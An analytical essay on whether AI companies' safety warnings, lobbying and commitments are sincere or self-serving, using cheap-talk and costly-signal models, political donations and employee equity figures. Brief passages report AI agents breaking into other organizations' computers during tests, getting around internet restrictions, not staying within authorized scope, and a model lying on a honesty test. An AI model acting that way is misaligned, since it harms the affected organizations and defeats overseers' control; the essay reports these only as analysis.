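Anthropic's record fits the theory better, because it has repeatedly supported new rules. But it has also tried to make them lighter. In autumn 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress leaked. In *AI #191*, thezvi describes it as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker, and says that Anthropic's first explanations made things worse. A company that wanted to use regulation to crush smaller competitors would have little reason to seek lighter rules.

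A weak law can still be a form of capture if it replaces stronger ones. The Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would write the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and increase funding for the government's AI testing center. In return, Leicht writes in *The Flood*, it would override many state laws on AI. Whether that is a good trade depends on which state laws would disappear and how easily Congress could strengthen the federal one later. A company might support such a bill because it would improve safety, because it would be convenient for the company, or for both reasons.

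Some proposals would also protect companies. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given the developers of certified models a defense against some lawsuits. A company's support for such a bill is weak evidence that it is concerned about safety, because the company would benefit from the legal defense.

### Who would pay for the rules

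Rules favor large companies when the cost of following them is roughly fixed. If compliance cost every company $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but only 0.03% for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace.

SB 53 largely avoids this problem by applying its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, Amodei replied that the company had supported this exemption to protect startups and had proposed an early version of it. His reply is strong for SB 53, although a company just above the threshold would still bear a heavier burden than Anthropic.

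If the costs rise with model size, large companies gain even less. Alexander has estimated that safety rules would add at most 1% to 2% to the cost of training, according to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. At the rate Anthropic spent on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, that would be about $120 million to $240 million a year. A competitor that could pay for the training could almost certainly pay the added cost.

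Other rules would affect companies very differently:

| Rule | Cost to OpenAI and Anthropic | Cost to competitors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety plans for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Small | Small for large companies, almost none for startups |
| Limits on selling advanced chips to China | None directly | High for Chinese developers |
| Making developers responsible for models that anyone can download | Small, because they keep their best models closed | High for DeepSeek, Mistral and others |
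| Government power to block the training of a dangerous model | High | High for anyone at the frontier |
| A speed limit on AI that improves AI | High | High, and harder to catch up |

Support for the chip limits fits the capture theory best. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI now backs an effort in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips. OpenAI would sacrifice nothing, while some of its cheapest competitors would lose computing power. The policy may still be wise for national security. Huang's dismissal of the danger also suits his company, which would lose sales under the limits.

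On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's listing, Amodei published five principles for AI legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile summary, says they include risk assessments before a new frontier model is trained, testing by government agencies or organizations they license, and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. The government could block a company from training a model as well as from releasing it. These rules would restrict Anthropic at least as much as almost anyone, so proposing them is better evidence of sincerity than supporting chip limits.

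They could still help Anthropic keep its position. Suppose it is four months ahead of a competitor and the law makes both improve at the same pace. The competitor can no longer close the gap with a burst of effort. Anthropic gives up some growth but becomes harder to overtake. Whether that is good for its shareholders depends on how likely it was to lose the lead without the law.

Critics also object to the people who might do the testing. The American Conservative says that Model Evaluation and Threat Research, the nonprofit that investigated the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Model Evaluation and Threat Research says it takes no money from AI companies. These ties are a good reason for the government, not Anthropic,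 to choose and pay the evaluators, though they don't show that the nonprofit's findings are biased.

OpenAI has discussed a more direct way of tying the government to its success. Its executives reportedly suggested giving the United States 5% of the company, which would have been worth

5% × $852 billion = $42.6 billion

at OpenAI's valuation in the first half of 2026, according to Notes from the Circus. If a safety rule then reduced OpenAI's value by 20%, the government would lose about $8.5 billion by enforcing it. Regulators would have the same conflict of interest as the founders. Anthropic has held no comparable talks with the administration, the essay says.

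### The founders' political money

Donations show which rules people will pay for, although the sums are small for billionaires. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and other technology investors started Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network supports candidates who want a national framework for AI, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million in 2025. In September 2026, he backed out of giving another $25 million.

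On the other side, the Public First network supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's advocacy group, Public First Action, in February 2026.

The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked the spending through campaign filings, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the results. The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose Bores. He lost in June, but said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

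Leading the Future then became more careful. By October 26, it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million in cash. It had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules. This may make it hard for outsiders to find out which AI executives paid for which advertisements.

Most of the network's candidates in close races lost in November, including Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican who had received more than $2 million in support. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). This overstates what the results show, because Republicans lost across the country and their candidates might have lost whatever they thought about AI. Outside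 groups in general also often backed losers. Only 44% of the $3.2 billion they spent on general election races with a declared result backed the winner, according to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026).

Musk spent much more. Hindustan Times' *US midterms 2026* (2026) reports that his America PAC raised $216 million and spent $172 million. But the PAC supports Republicans generally, and Musk's companies depend on government decisions about rocket contracts and car regulations as well as AI, so its spending shows little about which AI rules he wants.

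Brockman's donations are hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI spreads fear to get strict rules. His money helped defeat a candidate who wrote a safety law that would apply to both OpenAI and its largest competitors. He gave it personally, not on OpenAI's behalf, but his fortune depends on the company. The spending looks like an attempt to keep regulation light and national.

Anthropic's $20 million gift is consistent with both sincere concern and regulatory capture, because Public First supports rules that would bind Anthropic and its competitors. The gift is also too small to show much conviction. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than three hours. Brockman's $25 million is likewise less than 0.1% of the value of his OpenAI stake.

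Much larger sums may follow. Leicht expects many newly rich employees of AI companies to spend money on politics, and worries that nearly all of it will go to a handful of like-minded organizations in Washington. Like the charities the founders plan to support, those organizations would then have an interest in the share prices of the companies they want to regulate.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups want AI left unregulated and therefore promote the story that safety concerns are a paid influence campaign. He also says that the groups warning about AI are well funded and deserve skepticism. An investor in startups gains from light regulation just as an established company might gain from heavy regulation, so the question of who benefits applies to the accusers too.

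### What would tell the explanations apart

If warnings work as advertisements, AI companies' shares should tend to rise after them. The few cases so far are mixed. In September, AI companies' shares fell after Amodei called for a slowdown, but Anthropic's rose 15.9% on November 30, when he published his legislative principles and said the company had delayed work on its next model. Other news could explain either movement.

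Researchers would need many more cases. Suppose that Anthropic's shares typically move 6% a day for unrelated reasons, and that a warning adds 2% on average. The uncertainty in the average effect shrinks with the square root of the number of warnings. To get it down to 1%, half the size of the effect, researchers would need

(6% ÷ 1%)² = 36 warnings,

all on different days and none close to other important news. That would take years. An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could give several hundred business customers the same description of a model, add a danger warning to half of the copies, and ask how much each customer would pay. Comparing warnings about misuse with warnings about loss of control would also show whether danger sells only when it sounds like skill.

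The distraction theory predicts that companies will talk about extinction more often when they face lawsuits or bills about present harms. Anyone with an archive of the companies' speeches could check this.

The most useful evidence about regulatory capture would be a company's position on a rule that hurt it more than its competitors. Anthropic could, for example, support a law that restricted the largest closed models but not smaller open-weight ones. The law would slow Anthropic down while cheaper competitors caught up, so a company that used fear only to protect its market would not support it. If Anthropic instead made its support depend on restricting open-weight models too, its motive would be harder to judge. Those models could be dangerous, since nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them, but they are also the competition Anthropic has most reason to fear.

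## What safety promises cost, and which were kept

Supporting a law that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors would be good evidence of its motives because it would be expensive. Any company can promise to be careful, so outsiders can likewise learn more about a safety commitment from what the company gives up to keep it.

### What a listener can learn from cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the same to make whether or not it is true. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing.

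Suppose a company knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and every level is equally likely. The government wants precautions that match the danger, while the company wants them 0.1 lower. The company can call the danger "low" or "high", and nobody can check. In Crawford and Sobel's model, it will draw the line at

0.5 + (2 × 0.1) = 0.7.

The government knows that the company says "low" when the danger is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. It therefore sets precautions at the average danger each word could stand for, 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". At a danger of exactly 0.7, the company wants precautions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to move the line. The company says "low" too often, but the government still learns something. If the gap between the precautions they want grows from 0.1 to 0.25, the line reaches 1, and the government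 learns nothing because the company says "low" whatever the danger.

An AI company's founders would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so their interests partly overlap with the public's. The overlap is smaller when they decide whether to release a model next month, because the company would keep all the revenue and bear only part of any harm.

### When an expensive act shows sincerity

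A costly signal is an action that takes too much money or effort to be worthwhile for someone who only wants to appear sincere. Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 with the example of a university degree. If studying is easier for able people, a degree can show an employer that its holder is able, even if the course taught nothing useful.

For an AI company, suppose that being believed is worth B and that an act of caution costs c. A sincere company also values the extra safety itself, at v. An insincere company will act only if B is greater than c, and a sincere one will act if B + v is greater than c. The act therefore separates them only when

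B < c < B + v.

The table shows what happens when B is 10 and v is 5.

| Cost of the act | Insincere company's gain | Sincere company's gain | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 15 − 4 = 11 | Both |
| 12 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 15 − 12 = 3 | Only the sincere company |
| 16 | 10 − 16 = −6 | 15 − 16 = −1 | Neither |

If the act costs 4, it is not evidence of sincerity, even though the company paid for it. If it costs 16, even a sincere company refuses, so breaking an expensive promise does not prove that the company never meant it. Publicizing the act does not prove insincerity either, because a sincere company gains only 5 from the safety itself when the act costs 12, so the act is worthwhile only if people notice.

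A safety measure is only as strong a signal as its net cost. If a delay costs a company $1 billion in sales but saves it $800 million in lawsuits, the net cost is $200 million.

In 2023, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described four ways to send a costly signal in AI. A company can bind itself with a public promise, pay an upfront cost that it cannot recover, accept costs that continue for years, or pay an upfront cost that it may later earn back. Most safety commitments are public promises, which put little burden on a company until it wants to break them.

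### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. If the company could not build them in time, it had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0 of the policy, released on February 24, 2026.

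Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, it had found it hard to tell when a model crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had become less interested in AI safety. Third, one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible", according to a RAND report that Anthropic cited. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition".

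The original promise was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version extended the exception to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They say Anthropic still gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct it.

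Before version 3.0, Anthropic promised strong safeguards and reserved the right to weaken them if competitors did not match them. It now promises weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing safeguards, including those it introduced in May 2025 against chemical and biological weapons, which it said it had been able to implement alone.

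Anthropic gave up little by making the promise in 2023, when the most expensive thresholds were probably years away. Breaking it does not seem to have put off many customers, since Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the change. But breaking the promise did damage Anthropic's reputation among people who follow AI safety closely. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many of them believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

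But the change is weak evidence that Anthropic was insincere in 2023. A pause that lasted years could have lost the company its place at the frontier, and a sincere company might refuse to accept that loss if it thought competitors would take over. Williams and Freund, who were at first rather negative about the new policy, decided that being honest about such limits was better than keeping a promise Anthropic would not follow. They also saw that the new policy gave something up, because an actual pause would have been a credible signal that the company considered the danger serious, and might have persuaded governments to act.

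The old policy also had a flaw that would have weakened it even if Anthropic had kept it. Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and deciding that one had could have been enormously expensive. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But he is Daniela Amodei's husband, and he stood to lose a great deal if the company had to stop.

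### The promises that replaced it

The new policy relies on publicity. Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It said missing the goals would reflect poorly on the company.

Anthropic has kept some of these promises. It published a *Risk Report* in August 2026, six months after the policy took effect. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on October 6 it met a goal set for January 1, 2027. The goal was to build a system that could find ways around the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident of solving this difficult research problem.

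These achievements are useful, but a company could keep such promises without being very sincere. A report costs little compared with a pause, and better safeguards let Anthropic sell stronger models. Anthropic also judged for itself whether it had met the goal. It can still change the rules, as the August report shows by listing new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

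The policy can still produce unwelcome news. On the eve of its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. That was an awkward time to tell investors that its models had become more dangerous. But hiding this from people about to buy shares would have been legally risky, so Anthropic may have disclosed it more to avoid lawsuits than out of concern about AI.

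### Promises at OpenAI, Google and xAI

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. If another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its requirements. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it would first have to:

- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
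- conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm; and
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism at the time. It makes OpenAI's promise easier to keep, because OpenAI no longer has to accept the full disadvantage of being more careful than a competitor. But OpenAI stated the exception openly and in advance, and having to announce each use restrains it. The clause is best read as narrowing the promise rather than breaking it. Its weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

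Gallagher reports that in February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, that classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to test for that ability.

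Other companies have interpreted their rules just as generously. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. In February 2026, Google released an improved version of a Gemini model, whose score on a reasoning test had risen from 31.1% to 84.6%. Google said its safety evaluations of an earlier model covered the new one. It later said further tests had confirmed the model was safe, but did not say it had published them.

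Gallagher works with the Midas Project, which tracks broken safety promises, so a critic chose these cases. But xAI's case is hard to explain away, because the limit was a number and the company exceeded it within a week. Axios reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds.

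### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In the same month that it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic rejected the US Defense Department's terms for using Claude because it would not allow the model to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department cut its use of Claude and labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified military networks.

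Anthropic lost a customer and made an enemy of a government that could hurt it in other ways. Dario Amodei later wrote that the company's public stance "could have seriously damaged the company's future". It did not, and in May investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. But the cost of a signal depends on what the company could expect when it sent it. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion has an expected cost of $10 billion, even if the loss never comes.

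The refusal probably also helped Anthropic with some employees and customers, and because Anthropic sells itself as principled, it would have looked foolish if it had given way. But few companies would start a dispute with the Pentagon as marketing, because they could not predict how far the government would go in response. The refusal is therefore some of the better evidence that Anthropic will give up money for its principles.

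The dispute is less useful as evidence about catastrophic risk, because it was about what the military could do with Claude, and refusing to sell to one customer does not slow the development of more powerful models. OpenAI's deal also shows that a company may achieve little if it is the only one to refuse.

### Holding back Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which it claimed could discover thousands of unfixed flaws in all the major operating systems and web browsers. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic gave access to only around forty companies so that they could repair their systems first. An unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach the model on the day of the announcement.

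Amodei explained the decision in October in a reply to the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin, which thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic already had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thought Anthropic had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

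Anthropic has not said how much money it lost. Its revenue figures imply that it took in about $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If an earlier release would have raised that by 10%, the delay cost about

$11.6 billion × 10% ≈ $1.2 billion,

plus whatever a lost lead costs in later sales. But the restricted release also brought enormous publicity for a model so powerful that the public could not have it. If that raised investors' valuation of Anthropic by just 1%, the gain in May was worth

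$965 billion × 1% ≈ $9.7 billion.

Both percentages are guesses, and nobody outside the company can measure the real figures. If the guesses are right, a company that didn't care about safety would have done the same.

Anthropic may have had other reasons for the delay. It was short of computing power and might have struggled to serve everyone. It could also have faced lawsuits and angry governments if criminals had used Mythos to break into hospitals or banks. thezvi suspects that other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice in several of the cases Amodei mentioned, though he does not think any of them were nefarious schemes.

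The delay had a safety benefit whatever the motive, because many companies could repair their systems before models with similar abilities became widely available. It also cost far more than OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, which people often compare it to. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator built by a team that Amodei led, and released it in stages over the year. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it gave up almost no revenue.

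### Pauses after the agents escaped

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. After another agent got around its internet restrictions on September 20, OpenAI stopped most other work in which its most capable models could use tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

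Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, according to Fortune (2026), and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. OpenAI introduced monitoring that warns its staff within 30 minutes of worrying behavior and pauses the model if they cannot resolve the problem in that time.

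These measures were expensive, especially for OpenAI, which was seeking new investment while it held back a finished model. Both companies also admitted faults in their own products. Because they had strong reasons to hide those faults, the admissions are more credible than a general warning about AI.

But the incidents left OpenAI little choice. Its agents had attacked another company, and politicians were demanding explanations. Business customers also do not want an agent that ignores its instructions, so GPT-6.1 Astra was a defective product as well as a dangerous one. A carmaker that recalls cars with faulty brakes acts responsibly, but perhaps only to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI would give better evidence of its priorities by shelving a model that did everything its customers asked but could help a terrorist make a virus.

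### The proposal to pace the frontier

Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* made three proposals, which he summarized in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would control the pace of AI together. The United States would seek an agreement on AI safety with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports.

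Anthropic adopted only the first proposal unilaterally. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. This did not break a promise, since the call to slow down covered only future models, but it shows how little Anthropic gave up at the time by making the call.

A promise to slow down only if everyone else does costs little if the others are unlikely to agree. In the earlier example, being believed was worth 10 and the act cost 12. If the company has to act only when its competitors agree, and there is a 5% chance of that, the expected cost is

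5% × 12 = 0.6.

An insincere company would give up 0.6 to gain 10. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar complaint in June, when Anthropic raised the idea of a global pause. According to The Executive Brief, he called it an "incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric" that was "perfectly timed for the IPO".

Conditional promises can still be useful. In the version of the two-company race where one reckless company sets the risk for everyone, a company that fears catastrophe enough will slow down, but only if the other does too. Two such companies could keep rushing because neither knows what the other wants. An announcement could solve that problem even if making it required no sacrifice. So the essay might have done some good even though it was poor evidence of sincerity.

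A better test is whether the company tries to make the condition come true. Williams and Freund argued in early 2026 that if Anthropic believed only regulation could solve the problem, it should push harder for strong rules. Its record since then is mixed. In June, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block releases. But according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the draft bill that Anthropic showed to Congress in autumn would let the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Six weeks after the draft became public, Amodei proposed letting the government block training as well. Anthropic may have listened to criticism, but it may also have been asking for less in private than in public.

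OpenAI published a similar appeal on November 30, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches points out that the appeal has no numerical limit, timetable or means of enforcement. Without them, OpenAI can hardly break its promise, so it gave up almost nothing by making it.

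The promise to admit evaluators was different because it placed a burden on Anthropic whatever its competitors did. Outsiders may discover embarrassing problems, and staff have to spend time protecting trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators in, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says neither has given them fully employee-like access. The companies have therefore kept part of the promise but scaled back the burdensome part.

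### The six-week delay

In the second essay, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment with human values and intentions. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety work, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur).

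*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a four-month lead, the pause would use up about a third of it. OpenAI's pauses followed accidents, but Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted this one, which makes it better evidence that Anthropic will give up time voluntarily.

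Tech Trenches raises several objections. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule or will see the training begin, so outsiders cannot check that a delay took place. Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The delay did not affect the products Anthropic was already selling, and the company had released two new models on November 9. It had also mentioned the delay among the risks to investors in its October prospectus, so critics could say it announced the same sacrifice twice.

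The prospectus supports Anthropic's case. Lying in it would have been illegal, so there probably was a delay, as Tech Trenches accepts. Anthropic also made the decision before its shares went on sale, when looking slow could have lowered the price. If it had wanted only praise, it would have had little reason to put the news among dozens of pages of risks, although the law may have required it to.

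Investors did not seem to mind. The stock was up about 7% on the morning of the essay and finished the day 15.9% higher. But MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced funds that track them to buy the shares. The rise therefore can't show that caution was profitable. If caution was profitable, the delay would be weaker evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company would have wanted the same boost.

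Anthropic also introduced a rule that staff must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Anthropic released new models on September 22 and November 9, which are 48 days apart. If every release counted, researchers would have to use the older model for

14 ÷ 48 ≈ 29%

of the time. The true cost is probably much smaller, because the older model is nearly as good. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, and Tech Trenches found no sign that anyone outside checks. Amodei's proposed law would require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days, which would be far more expensive.

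Some people who share Amodei's concerns wanted a much bigger sacrifice. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says Amodei's essay is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough. He wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations over an international slowdown. A six-week delay would not show China this, because China could not verify it and Anthropic would soon make up the time.

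Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The promise includes no stated test for reaching that conclusion, so Anthropic could keep building for years without breaking it. thezvi notes that Amodei does not explain why he expects to notice if he is wrong.

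### Adding up the evidence

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei argued that Anthropic's sacrifices over the past year far outweighed the decisions its critics complain about. Besides the Pentagon dispute and the Mythos delay, he listed several actions that had lost the company money or allies.

| What Anthropic did | What it cost | Why it might have done so anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set strict filters against biological weapons | Blocks legitimate biologists, and competitors advertise looser filters | Avoiding blame for an attack |
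| Refused to sell to companies under Chinese control | Lost sales | Good relations with Washington |
| Supported limits on chip exports to China | Friction with suppliers it depends on | The limits slow down Chinese competitors |
| Supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular | Political attacks | Mild rules might head off stricter ones |

The biological filters are the most persuasive of these. They are a daily expense for Anthropic and annoy customers it wants to keep, and few members of the public notice them. If Anthropic gains little from being believed here, even a moderate sacrifice is evidence that it is sincere.

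Calvin's list included the weaker scaling policy, the draft bill, $500 billion of computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that the deals and the research spending were ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. He defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better.

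Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose that a listener starts with a 50% belief that a company is sincere, and then sees five sacrifices, each 1.5 times as likely to come from a sincere company as from an insincere one. If the sacrifices are independent, the odds of sincerity rise to

1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1, or 88%.

Three decisions that point just as strongly the other way would lower the odds to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. In practice, a single plan to build a reputation for caution could explain all five sacrifices, in which case they should count for little more than one. Amodei and Calvin also each chose examples that suited their argument.

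The main difficulty is that nobody knows how much a company gains from being believed, and the gain differs between companies. Anthropic markets itself as the careful company, so it gains more from looking careful than xAI would. A six-week model delay by xAI should impress outsiders more than an equally costly one by Anthropic, because xAI has less of a reputation to protect. Critics can therefore dismiss almost anything Anthropic does as advertising, and its admirers can excuse almost any broken promise as too expensive to keep.

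Companies could make their promises more credible by putting money behind them. For example, Anthropic could give an independent body $10 billion to hold, and agree to lose it if the company released a model that failed certain tests. A company that kept its promise would get the money back and lose only the use of it in the meantime. A company that expected to break its promise would expect to lose the $10 billion, so it would make the promise only if being believed were worth more than that. The independent body would have to run the tests itself, since a company with $10 billion at stake would have another reason to decide its model had passed.

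## Employees, former employees and outside researchers

An independent body that tested AI models would need staff who understand them. Most people with that knowledge work for an AI company, used to work for one or need a company's permission to study its models. They are also best placed to contradict a founder who calls a model safe, so their own financial interests matter.

### What Anthropic's employees own

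Anthropic's employees, not counting the founders, held stock awards worth about $232 billion at the offer price of $83, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026). That is a mean of nearly $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 workers, raised by several hundred very large holdings. CBS News, citing CNBC, described a similar mean, more than $40 million, as what a typical worker could be worth. The table shows how unevenly the stock is spread, using estimates by Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. The last two rows were calculated by subtraction.

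| Value of holding | Employees |
| --- | --- |
| Over $100 million | About 600 |
| $10 million to $100 million | About 2,800 |
| $1 million to $10 million | About 1,700 |
| Under $1 million | About 200 |

The median employee ranks 2,650th in wealth, below nearly three-quarters of the second group, and so probably has well under $40 million.

Other estimates are lower. Investors told CNBC that at least 400 early employees could have $100 million or more. The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million in vested equity, meaning equity they have already earned, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The prospectus does not list individual employees' holdings, so outsiders cannot tell which estimate is most accurate.

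When people joined matters more than how senior they are. Options that Anthropic granted through 2023 let employees buy shares at an average of 52 cents. An assistant who received 200,000 of them would have a paper gain of

200,000 × ($83.00 − $0.52) ≈ $16.5 million.

The employees who have been at a company longest could best judge whether it has become less careful, but they also tend to have the most money at stake.

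### How vesting and lock-ups reward staying and silence

Vesting makes it expensive to resign. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, VCCircle reports. People had to keep working at the company to get the other $46 billion. Spread over the whole staff, that is

$46 billion ÷ 5,300 ≈ $8.7 million

each, and it leaves out another kind of award, restricted stock units, which can also be unvested. A researcher who resigned in protest would lose this money, while one who objected privately and stayed would keep it.

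Limits on selling shares give people a reason to keep quiet even after they leave. Employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. Someone with $20 million in vested shares could sell $2 million on the first day, leaving $18 million that depended on the share price. A public warning that cut the price by 1% would then cost that person $180,000. One researcher's warning would rarely move the price that much, but a warning from a group of respected safety staff might.

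Many employees must also schedule later sales in advance, according to Mint. The rule exists to prevent insider trading and benefits the public, but it means that an employee who discovers a serious problem cannot simply sell and then speak out.

Wealth can make people more independent too. An employee with $2 million in the bank can risk annoying an employer. If employees stay quiet because their shares are unvested or unsaleable, more of them should resign or criticize the company once those restrictions loosen. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, so what they do in the months after that will help test this explanation.

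So far, few people have left. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, attributes this to what they would give up by leaving, while Dario Amodei attributes it to "alignment with the mission". According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, Amodei said in 2025 that Meta was trying to buy that alignment by offering AI researchers enormous pay packages, which he thought could not work.

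A study that year by the investment firm SignalFire found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired from 2021 to early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Both explanations fit Anthropic's figure. But DeepMind's retention was almost as high, and its staff receive Alphabet shares that they can sell on the stock market once they vest, so shares that are hard to sell can't be the only reason people stay.

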